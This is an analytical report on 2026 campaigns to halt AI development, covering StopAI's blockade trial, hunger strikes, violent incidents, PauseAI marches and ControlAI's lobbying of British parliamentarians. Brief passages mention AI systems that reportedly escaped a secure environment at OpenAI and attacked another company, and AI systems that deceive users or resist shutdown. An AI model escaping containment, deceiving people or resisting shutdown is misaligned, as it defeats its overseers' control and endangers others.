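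In 2026, Kaufmyn became the first StopAI member to go on trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. That is difficult in California, where a defendant must show, among other things, that the harm was immediate and that there was no adequate legal alternative. The police had offered Kaufmyn the legal alternative of standing on the pavement a few feet away. She could reply that this would not have stopped OpenAI, though chaining the doors of its empty office also failed to do so.

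It is unclear whether the judge, Michael Begert, allowed the jury to consider necessity. The defence did get some of its argument into court through expert testimony from Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had spoken at PauseAI's Brussels conference. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, reported that the jurors were not persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law. This is consistent with the jury having considered and rejected the necessity defence, but the reporter may have inferred the jurors' reasoning from the verdict.

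In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, a decision Mishaan attributed to "first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of speech and assembly. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which credit for time served reduced to seven. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that he also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She entered jail on 14 August, aged 69.

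### Who heard the argument

The blockades drew much patchier attention than Reichstadter suggested in late 2025, when he said they had been noticed around the world. On the morning the trial opened, Kaufmyn and about 20 StopAI members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came. Kaufmyn partly blamed the short notice she had received from the court.

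Coverage of the verdict focused mostly on the offence. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins described the chain, the padlock and the refusal to move, but did not mention why the protesters wanted to close OpenAI. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) opened with the chained entrance and the list of charges.

The jail term was much better at getting Kaufmyn's message across. News outlets emphasized the claim that she was the first person jailed for protesting against AI. This is slightly misleading, because the police had already put Reichstadter in San Francisco County Jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm" about AI. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman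 aged 69* (2026) quoted her complaint that AI executives know the dangers and carry on regardless. These reports still led with the novelty of the sentence, but they included at least a short version of her reasons.

Kaufmyn's best opportunity to make her case came when the American news programme Democracy Now! recorded her speaking from jail for *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She said that companies were racing to build systems that would eventually take control and might kill everyone. She then discussed Israel's use of AI in Gaza, surveillance, fascism, unemployment, suicides and mass shootings, and claimed that technology executives expect to upload their minds and become immortal. Listeners would have learned that she thought AI was dangerous, but probably not that StopAI wanted a permanent international ban, which she never mentioned.

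The punishment did more to spread the argument than the blockade or the trial did, but it came 18 months after the protest. That is a long wait for a group whose members believed, as Kaufmyn put it in November 2025, that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

The arrests showed commitment, as StopAI had hoped. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026), a human rights group's statement condemning Kaufmyn's imprisonment, reports that some supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". But StopAI needed this commitment to bring in other people, and there is little sign that it did. About 20 protesters came to City Hall when the trial opened, and about 20 came when Kaufmyn announced her sentence. PauseAI's rally in London that November, where nobody had to risk arrest, drew around 1,000.

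StopAI had promised that the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction. Russell's testimony did not win the jurors over on any count, and Kaufmyn said afterwards that the result "made me disappointed in humans". Her disappointment seems misplaced, because the jurors had to decide whether she had broken the law, and someone completely convinced by Russell could still think that she had.

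StopAI may also not have been the first to get an expert on AI risk in front of a jury. Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which another Bay Area jury heard that spring. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that AI's dangers kept coming up in that trial despite a warning from the judge. The case was about OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit, so nobody asked the jurors to rule on extinction. But the case suggests that campaigners don't have to break the law for a jury to hear from such an expert.

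Nothing indicates that the blockade changed OpenAI's behaviour, and the company did not respond to KQED's questions about it. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, around the time Kaufmyn was in jail, but *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (Lazarus, 2026) linked the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Connor Leahy of ControlAI appears to have been describing this incident when he said on the same Democracy Now! programme that a swarm of AI systems had broken out of a secure environment at OpenAI and attacked another company. A safety failure of that kind explains the pause far better than a protest from the previous year.

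No official appears to have changed position because of the blockade either. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, but according to Khan he based the request on recent incidents and the potential for misuse. By the time of the sentencing, StopAI had barely reached the stage of contact with lawmakers on the five-stage scale.

Kaufmyn seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. After her conviction she said StopAI was turning from company executives to the legislators in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party. This is ordinary lobbying, which she could have done without a conviction, and city supervisors cannot ban AI development nationally or worldwide.

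### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could wipe out humanity and call for an end to its development. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Reichstadter had left StopAI in August after internal disputes, so the strike was his own project, although some later coverage treated it as StopAI's.

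A hunger strike avoids some of the problems of a blockade. It is legal, it harms nobody but the striker, and a reporter can hardly describe it without explaining what the striker wants. The Verge, Business Insider and Futurism covered the two strikes, while StopAI's press conference at the start of Kaufmyn's trial attracted one local outlet.

The hunger strikes drew press coverage, but neither company responded or made any concession. Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and stopped when, in his words, his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not met him or replied. A hunger strike puts pressure on its target when the target would look responsible for a death, and Anthropic apparently judged that it could wait.

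### The break with Kirchner and the attack on Altman's home

StopAI fell out with Kirchner in November 2025. In July, StopAI (2025) had advertised a protest with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" By November it had begun to talk about more than extinction, and it had recently elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who believed people shut down when campaigners frighten them too much. According to Morgan, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated by the change. He later came back and asked for access to the group's money, and when he did not get it he hit Hall several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

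Kirchner apologised, but StopAI expelled him, and he then disappeared. A member of the group warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and on 21 November OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Members of StopAI told the press they knew of no specific threat, though the group had said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon. No attack followed. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, StopAI's members still had not seen Kirchner, and she used the livestream of her press conference to ask him to get in touch.

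PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and stressed that it had no connection with him or with StopAI. StopAI reported Kirchner, one of its own founders, to the police and then made the assault public. Friends told reporters that Kirchner had been under great stress and was consumed by fear that AI would harm his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to StopAI, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. StopAI closed the year with a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies.

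The worst violence came on 10 April 2026, when somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On StopAI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. StopAI says that someone answered with a firm yes and that he did not post there again.

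Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore added that the server belonged to the global organisation and that he had no role in PauseAI US. These answers seem reasonable, since anyone can join a public chat server. The question about violence looks like a warning sign in hindsight, but a moderator could hardly have reported it to the police.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI risk campaigners, thinks the groups still bear some responsibility. She told Goldman that "young, anxious followers" can become radicalised by apocalyptic talk even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring their concerns would cause resentment and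 make violence more likely.

Both could be right. Two troubled or violent people are too few to show that the movement's message causes violence, and many thousands have heard it without hurting anyone. But Kirchner's friends and Ellen, who had no wish to discredit the cause, also worried about what constant talk of imminent extinction does to some people.

### The argument over disruption

People who favour disruption mostly argue that the danger is urgent. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said outside Kaufmyn's trial that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and called for direct, nonviolent action. Kaufmyn, who believes extinction could be a few years away, asked people to consider what they would do if they believed the same. StopAI made the argument more bluntly in its proposal, writing that criminal records do not matter "if we're all dead".

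If the premise is right, drastic action that worked would easily be worth a week in jail. But the premise does not show that such action would work, and StopAI concedes in its own proposal that "peaceful civil disobedience may not work either". Chaining an empty office is a poor test of what thousands of people could do by blocking data centres every day. StopAI has never had nearly that many people, and its blockades have not attracted them.

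After the attack on Altman's home, Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising matters more than ever, "to give people something other than violence to do". This is plausible, and it is a good reason for StopAI to enforce its rules strictly, but the two known cases offer it little support. Kirchner had helped found such an outlet and reportedly gave up on nonviolence anyway, and Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful groups before he allegedly attacked Altman's home.

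Opponents of disruption worry about its effect on other activists and the public. Elmore was on her way to PauseAI US's events in Washington, which she called "democratic change through democratic means", when reporters began asking her about the firebombing. She felt the press was smearing her group. The damage came from an attack that StopAI also condemned, not from a sit-in, but the public may confuse PauseAI and StopAI because their names are similar. Jenkins objected to disruption itself, and said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

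Others think StopAI's message is a bigger problem than its methods. When the group announced its first blockade, it claimed that AI as capable as humans would be more than 99% likely to cause extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that this would "hurt your cause", because even most experts who worry about AI do not believe that figure and readers would dismiss the group as cranks. Another commenter replied that Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, had grown despite also going beyond what most scientists say. The organiser broadly accepted the first commenter's criticism.

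By early 2026 StopAI had moved somewhat closer to its critics. Members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring it, and Kaufmyn told Morgan that "we don't want the message to be all doom". StopAI now also talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses. This may attract more people, but they will not necessarily want a permanent ban. In August 2026 more than 30 students occupied a building housing OpenAI's Washington lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the occupation lasted two hours. According to Khan, the students were protesting about jobs, water use and the political influence of big technology companies.

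Disruption could also help a halt indirectly, through a radical flank effect, in which a movement's most radical groups change how much support its moderate ones receive. Researchers have tested this in experiments on other movements. A Democracy Now! broadcast may be an example from the movement to halt AI. After Kaufmyn's short recording from jail, the presenters interviewed Leahy at length. He called for governments to criminalise superintelligence and asked viewers to contact their lawmakers. However, he had also recently testified to Congress, and the incident at OpenAI was in the news, so the programme might have invited him anyway.

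## Marches and walkouts with wider anti-AI coalitions in 2026

Few people will risk arrest to stop AI, but joining a legal march takes much less commitment. During 2026 the largest marches grew from about 300 people to about 1,000. The crowds also became more mixed, as climate groups, unions, artists and students brought their own complaints about AI. Many of them did not call for a halt to AI development.

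### A year of small marches

The first large march passed the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind on 28 February. PauseAI's British chapter organised it with Pull The Plug, a group that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had set up a few months earlier. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

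Pull The Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion after the march, and a volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). The lower figure of 300 is the most credible because PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, explained how he counts. In the discussion of *One Year of PauseAI UK*, he wrote that his numbers usually reflect the most people present at one time. But he called the February figure "highly uncertain" because nobody could see the whole march at once.

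The next burst of protest came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, covered a PauseAI demonstration outside Downing Street on 15 September and reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, covered a protest at the large technology conference on 17 September. A march on OpenAI and Anthropic followed the next day. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, described the marchers as "a small but vocal contingent", but plainly disliked the protest and gave no headcount, so it is unclear how small the march was.

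The most ambitious event was a national walkout in the United States on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its organiser, Irreplaceable, is a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* at first listed 18 partner organisations, and a later version listed 22. The partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US was on the list.

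Turnout was poor for such a broad alliance. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City. Nobody seems to have counted the total turnout. If rallies averaged 25 to 60 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 3,000. This is a guess based on two sites, and a few large rallies elsewhere would make it too low.

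A month later, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters when the company's shares began trading. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026), they wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

In Europe, PauseAI focused on a treaty. Its French chapter called a march in Paris on 14 November, but no reliable attendance figure is available.

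A week later PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills put attendance at around 1,000 and wrote that PauseAI called it the group's largest rally to date. Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a Venezuelan newspaper report, said nearly 1,000, most of them young. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency, said "hundreds". All three would be roughly right if the crowd was a little under 1,000.

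Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug led a march along the same route on 5 December, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills estimated that this crowd also numbered in the hundreds.

### How much the growth means

Miller had claimed that attendance at PauseAI's British protests was doubling about every seven months. Growth from 300 in February to 1,000 in November is faster, at one doubling every five months. A commenter on Miller's post argued that PauseAI should claim only half of the February crowd, or 150 people, as its own supporters. Miller thought that figure was slightly too low. Starting from 150, the doubling time would be just over three months.

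The November march followed two months of alarming news, and nobody knows whether its crowd would come back in a quieter year. Attendance also depends on how much time a few organisers have, so it is not a direct measure of public alarm. In PauseAI (2026), the press release for the February march, Miller said that every protest was bigger than the last. He later conceded to the commenter that one in February 2025 had been smaller, because he was busy and had put far less work into it.

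The same commenter tried to estimate the chance that this growth would lead to Miller's scenario, in which a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a pause. He gave a 50% chance that attendance would keep doubling, a 10% chance of a serious but survivable AI accident, and a 10% chance that the government would respond as hoped, which multiply to 0.5%.

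Miller objected that the last two were not independent, because a government would be far more likely to act after an accident. He also put the chance of an accident at 30%, which raises the result to 7.5% if the government has even odds of responding. Miller seems right about the dependence, but most of the difference between the two estimates comes from guesses about accidents and governments, which can't be checked against attendance figures.

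### Why so few of the worried people march

These crowds look tiny compared with the number of Americans worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults, or about 170 million people, said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll from September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even if 3,000 people joined the October walkout, that would be fewer than one in 50,000 of the adults who said AI was developing too fast.

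Part of this gap comes from what the polls measure. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want labels on AI-generated videos, fewer data centres or more time to retrain for another job, and may never have considered a ban on training larger models. The 64% is a poor estimate of support for an AI halt, though it suggests that many people might be open to one.

A bigger reason is probably that people rank other things higher. Answering a pollster takes a few seconds, but going to a march takes up a Saturday, and changing a vote over AI means putting it above prices, health care or immigration. Wiblin doubts that people rank AI that high. The Quinnipiac figure doesn't show how many do, because it combines people who are "very" concerned with those who are "somewhat" concerned. A better question for campaigners would ask people to name the country's most important issue without showing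 them a list. A stricter one would ask whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked because of AI. Without such votes, members of Congress can ignore the polls, as PauseAI's theory predicts.

Even people who become activists can take years to act on what they believe. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a German newspaper's report on a September rally in Berlin, follows Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. As a computer science student ten or twelve years earlier, Schmidt already thought superintelligence was possible. But he expected it to take at least 50 years, doubted that anyone would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and assumed that other people would deal with it if someone tried. ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins, made it seem closer. Like Schmidt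 for most of that decade, many people who tell pollsters they are worried probably don't yet feel that they need to act themselves.

Some people also doubt that protest would achieve anything. An invitation to an MIT workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, acknowledged that many people felt "discouraged or powerless" under the current leadership of governments and companies. It then asked participants to help organise the October walkout.

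Signing up to a campaign is much easier than attending a rally. If the tens of thousands who joined in September were only 20,000, the November rally drew at most 5% of them. The true share was probably lower, because some of the marchers must have joined earlier. Many of those who joined in September would have lived too far from London to come.

PauseAI UK also has few people to persuade others. In the discussion of his post, Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that about 100 more would fairly reliably come when asked. He thought the group had a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers, which he defined as people giving five hours a month, before AI transformed the economy, or about a 50% chance with ten staff. His strategy relies on AI progress to frighten people and on PauseAI to organise those who are already frightened,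 and judging by these numbers, it is limited mainly by PauseAI's capacity to organise.

### The pledge to march on Washington

Supporters of one American campaign pledge to march on Washington against superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The condition is meant to avoid a small crowd. The campaign grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

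Many people would join a crowd of 100,000 but would not cross the country to stand with 200 others, so each waits for the rest. A conditional promise lets them all commit at once without risking a wasted trip. It also prevents a poorly attended march in the capital, which Congress would take as a sign that it could safely ignore the issue.

Some time after Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026, the pledge had only a little over 1,000 signatures, about 1% of its target. More people than that probably work on AI safety, so even many of the people most worried about AI had not signed. The number may have risen a lot since Coxon's resignation, but it would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach the target. Some of those who pledge will also not come on the day.

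PauseAI, by contrast, protests without waiting for large numbers. Only two people, Miller and Alistair Stewart, attended its first British protest, outside DeepMind's office in 2023. Small protests can be embarrassing, but they let a group train organisers, meet journalists and find out who turns up. A pledge provides little of this before it reaches its target. The two methods could still help each other, since people who have been to a local protest are more likely to believe that 100,000 others would go to Washington.

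### What the allies want

Protesters who want a halt to AI development can draw bigger crowds by joining other critics of AI. Supporters of a broad movement argue that people who fear extinction and people who dislike the power of technology companies both want public control over how companies develop AI, so they can march together even if their reasons differ.

The February march was the first real attempt at a wider coalition. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that people with different concerns had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Transformer found a wide range of opinions among the marchers. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies were using their work, and one had made a flag calling AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted the government to license legitimate uses of AI and ban the rest. Rachael Kent, an academic who had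 won a class action against Apple, gave a speech about corporate power that barely mentioned AI. Many marchers raised concerns about data centres' water use.

The people Transformer spoke to had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although it dominated the technology news. This suggests the coalition was reaching people far outside the usual AI safety circles, which PauseAI needs to do. But their demands differed widely, as the main events of the year show.

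| Event | Organisers | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | PauseAI: company heads should publicly back a pause. Pull The Plug: binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Transformer: about 300 at peak |
| London, 15 September | PauseAI UK | The government should stop companies developing the next generation of AI | No count |
| United States, 20 October | Irreplaceable and 22 partners | Freeze AI until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits | KQED: two dozen in San Francisco. No national count |
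| Paris, 14 November | PauseAI's French chapter | An international treaty to stop the AI race | No count |
| London, 21 November | PauseAI UK | A treaty pausing the training of the most advanced models | Mills: around 1,000 |
| London, 5 December | Extinction Rebellion, Pull The Plug | Democratic oversight, regulation and limits on data centres | Mills: hundreds |

The last two marches offer a rough test of whether a wider appeal brings more people, because they followed the same route in the same city two weeks apart. PauseAI's march, which called for a pause, drew about as many people as the broader march, or more. In San Francisco, too, the protest against recursive self-improvement was about four times the size of the rally for the walkout, despite the walkout's long list of partners.

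Other factors complicate both comparisons. Some Londoners may not have wanted to march twice in a fortnight, and Anthropic's stock market debut gave protesters an unusually good occasion. The February coalition also drew several times as many people as PauseAI had drawn alone the previous summer. Still, the evidence that allies increase turnout is weaker than one might expect. An organisation can endorse a walkout without getting many of its members to attend.

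### The dispute over drift

The evidence that allies change the demand is stronger. The walkout's organisers called for a freeze, but according to the MIT invitation it would end once there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. Congress could write such a plan before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence. PauseAI sets a much harder condition, that development stay paused until developers can build the models safely. Some participants' demands were softer still. News 12 reported that students were calling for stronger regulation and were worried about entry-level jobs and classmates who could no longer write essays without AI.

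In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for the December march, Pull The Plug asked the government to regulate AI but did not ask for a freeze. Its complaints were about misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and harm to marginalised groups. People signing up could choose to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, or tick "Other", but the form listed no bloc for people who feared human extinction.

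Miller, who considers the February march a great success, thinks PauseAI can handle this. He places the risks of AI on a single spectrum and sees unemployment and autonomous weapons as "a good stepping stone" towards concern about extinction. He admits that organisers are often tempted to water down their message for short-term gains. But, like da Rui, he relies on the group's name to protect its demand, and he expects it to attract people who worry about future AI in particular.

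This has worked only partly. The Turkish agency's report on the November rally described it as a call for stricter regulation, in both the headline and the account of the speeches. A government could tighten regulation without pausing AI development. Huck's long article about activists begins with the PauseAI volunteer Laiba Rehman, who thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years and cries about it a few times a week. The words "Forget killer robots" then introduce the article's discussion of redundancies.

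The attendee said that nobody changed their mind in the February discussion, which also casts doubt on the stepping-stone argument. But the attendee's complaint that PauseAI was silent on extinction may be unfair, because Transformer reported that the group's leaders spoke about existential risk. The speeches took place at several stops along the route, so the attendee may have missed some.

There are signs of influence in the other direction, however. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer who marched in February wrote "We were asking for a pause", although Pull The Plug had asked for citizens' assemblies. In September, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*, a Pull The Plug activist interrupted a London technology event and told the audience that people were frightened by the 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years.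 She went straight on to data centres and drought. Placards on the December march read "Stop AI before it stops us". Allies seem willing to use the extinction argument when it is in the news, but Pull The Plug has not yet made a halt one of its own demands.

Military AI might be a better common cause. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Irina Tavera of PauseAI spoke about them in February and compared the situation to the dawn of nuclear weapons, when, she said, countries could choose to cooperate. That comparison leads more naturally to a treaty than complaints about copyright do. But a weapons treaty could forbid certain military uses and still let companies train any model they liked.

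Most of the coalition's demands could also be met without a halt. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all" groups with concerns about AI to the December march and to an assembly afterwards, where people would discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. Britain's government could hold more citizens' assemblies, restrict data centres and pay artists for their work while the largest training runs continued. That would satisfy many of the people who marched beside PauseAI in February.

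## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

Unlike the coalitions that marched in 2026, ControlAI talks to lawmakers one at a time, and only about extinction. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that the group would count it as a failure if its staff spent their time on job losses or autonomous weapons. By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, about twice the number of politicians who supported PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind.

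### The Direct Institutional Plan

*The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out ControlAI's strategy in two steps. Campaigners first design policies that would prevent superintelligence. They then explain the danger to every relevant person in a democracy, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI admits that this approach is obvious, and calls the fact that nobody had seriously tried it a "massive failure of civic engagement". Anyone can follow the plan without joining the group.

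ControlAI wants each country to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, as well as AI abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research. Companies would need a licence to develop advanced AI, and before running a system they would have to show that it would not use a forbidden ability. Countries that adopted these rules would then press for a treaty.

ControlAI briefs lawmakers on the premise that they fail to act mainly because nobody has told them about the problem. Miotti and colleagues write that ControlAI had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that most of them had never heard anyone explain extinction risk or heard of the 2023 statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. Miotti and colleagues blame experts who worry in private but soften their language in public. In their experience, a single honest conversation often wins someone over.

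They also think their cause should need less money than most political fights, because almost nobody wants to die. Campaigners on each side of the American abortion debate spend heavily to counter each other, whereas extinction would kill everyone. But a halt would cost AI companies and their investors a great deal, and anyone who thinks the risk is small has good reason to oppose it. ControlAI can avoid the usual fight between interests only if nearly everyone comes to believe that superintelligence would probably kill them.

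This theory is closer to PauseAI's than it first looks, because Miotti and colleagues think awareness has to spread through the whole of society. They think ministers mostly follow the people and news around them, including colleagues, family, polls and likely election results, so they do not expect a government to act just because some lawmakers have had a briefing. Lawmakers are a sensible place to start because there are few enough of them for a small staff to reach.

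### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI divides its work with parliamentarians into five steps: cold contact, a briefing, a request to sign the statement, public remarks, and action in Parliament. It counts the results of each step, as a company tracks its sales. Miotti and colleagues like this method because they can give a new graduate one number and tell them to "make it go up".

The best account of the briefings is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work in Britain. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began, so its staff wrote to as many members as they could. García Martínez gave 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them in person, and only their staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the total and members of the House of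 Lords 35%. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. Their party made less difference than García Martínez had expected. A background in computing, an interest in problems that need international cooperation, or a child who worked in technology mattered more.

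One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, saying they might "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now mentions practical next steps much earlier. The exchange also suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem, since this person understood the danger but still needed something to do about it. Signing a statement is an easy first task.

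Staffers and MPs who saw an early version of ControlAI's statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

ControlAI then helps signatories with speeches, articles and parliamentary business. It counts a public declaration only if the lawmaker mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence, and had first been briefed by the group. When it had 120 signatories in Britain, it had counted 21 declarations there, so at most about one in six signatories had made one. The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. Later that year, Alex Sobel introduced an amendment on emergency shutdown powers and then the bill to ban superintelligence.

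### What a signatory agrees to

The statement first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called on the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then says that specialised AI helps science and the economy, whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

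The wording is cautious. The sentence about extinction only reports what others have said, so a sceptic could accept it as accurate. The final request concerns something the government had already promised, which makes it easy for a member of the governing party to sign. Binding regulation could mean compulsory testing, licences or accident reports, and a company could comply with all of them while training ever larger models.

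The middle sentence comes closer to calling for a ban, since someone who believes that superintelligence would compromise global security should presumably not want anyone to build it. But the statement does not draw that conclusion. According to García Martínez, the statement was a first step, and ControlAI began to argue more directly for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue.

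Des Browne, a former defence secretary whom ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists as a supporter, has gone much further than the statement. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Browne (2026) argued that all governments should in principle be able to agree on prohibiting superintelligence.

Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is a supporter with different views. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) describes her as leading the campaign's push for recognition of the threat. She told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards something that could threaten humanity, but also that Britain was falling behind in AI development. She defined success as heavy investment in British AI, formal recognition of the threat from superintelligence, and "guardrails". None of these requires a ban, and the investment could add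 another competitor to the race.

ControlAI counts Browne and Berger alike, so its total of 125 is a poor estimate of support for a halt. The letter backing Sobel's proposed ban, which has just over 70 signatures, is a better guide. Even if everyone who signed the letter also signed ControlAI's statement, they would make up less than 60% of the statement's signatories.

Berger's position also bears on a more serious objection, that telling powerful people about AI may make things worse. In the discussion of Miotti and colleagues' post, originally titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a commenter pointed out that Elon Musk's early fear of AI had led him to help start OpenAI, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI might become could likewise decide to build it first. A co-author replied that entrepreneurs start companies whatever they hear, while decisions in a democracy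 involve many more people, which should favour caution. Berger's remarks could support either side, because she takes the danger seriously and wants international rules but also wants her country to catch up.

### From zero to 125

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the fullest set of British figures. ControlAI's campaign had no signatories in December 2024 and 125 on 5 May 2026, a period the analysis treats as 16 months. Of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards, up from just over one in three in the first three months.

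García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. The total then rose steadily as ControlAI gave more briefings, until it had 40 to 50 signatures. After that, growth became "non-linear", in her words, as supporters began to introduce their colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and MPs were more willing to sign once they saw people they trusted on the list.

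ControlAI's published totals do not really fit the idea that support spread faster and faster between colleagues. The group had just over 20 signatories after its first three months, or about seven a month. ControlAI (2025) announced the 90th on 11 November, which works out to about eight a month since the pilot. Signatures came in a burst that autumn, with five in less than a week and the hundredth by December. But between 11 November and 5 May the total rose by only 35, or about six a month. Overall, growth was close to a straight line. If it had been accelerating, the months after November should have been the best.

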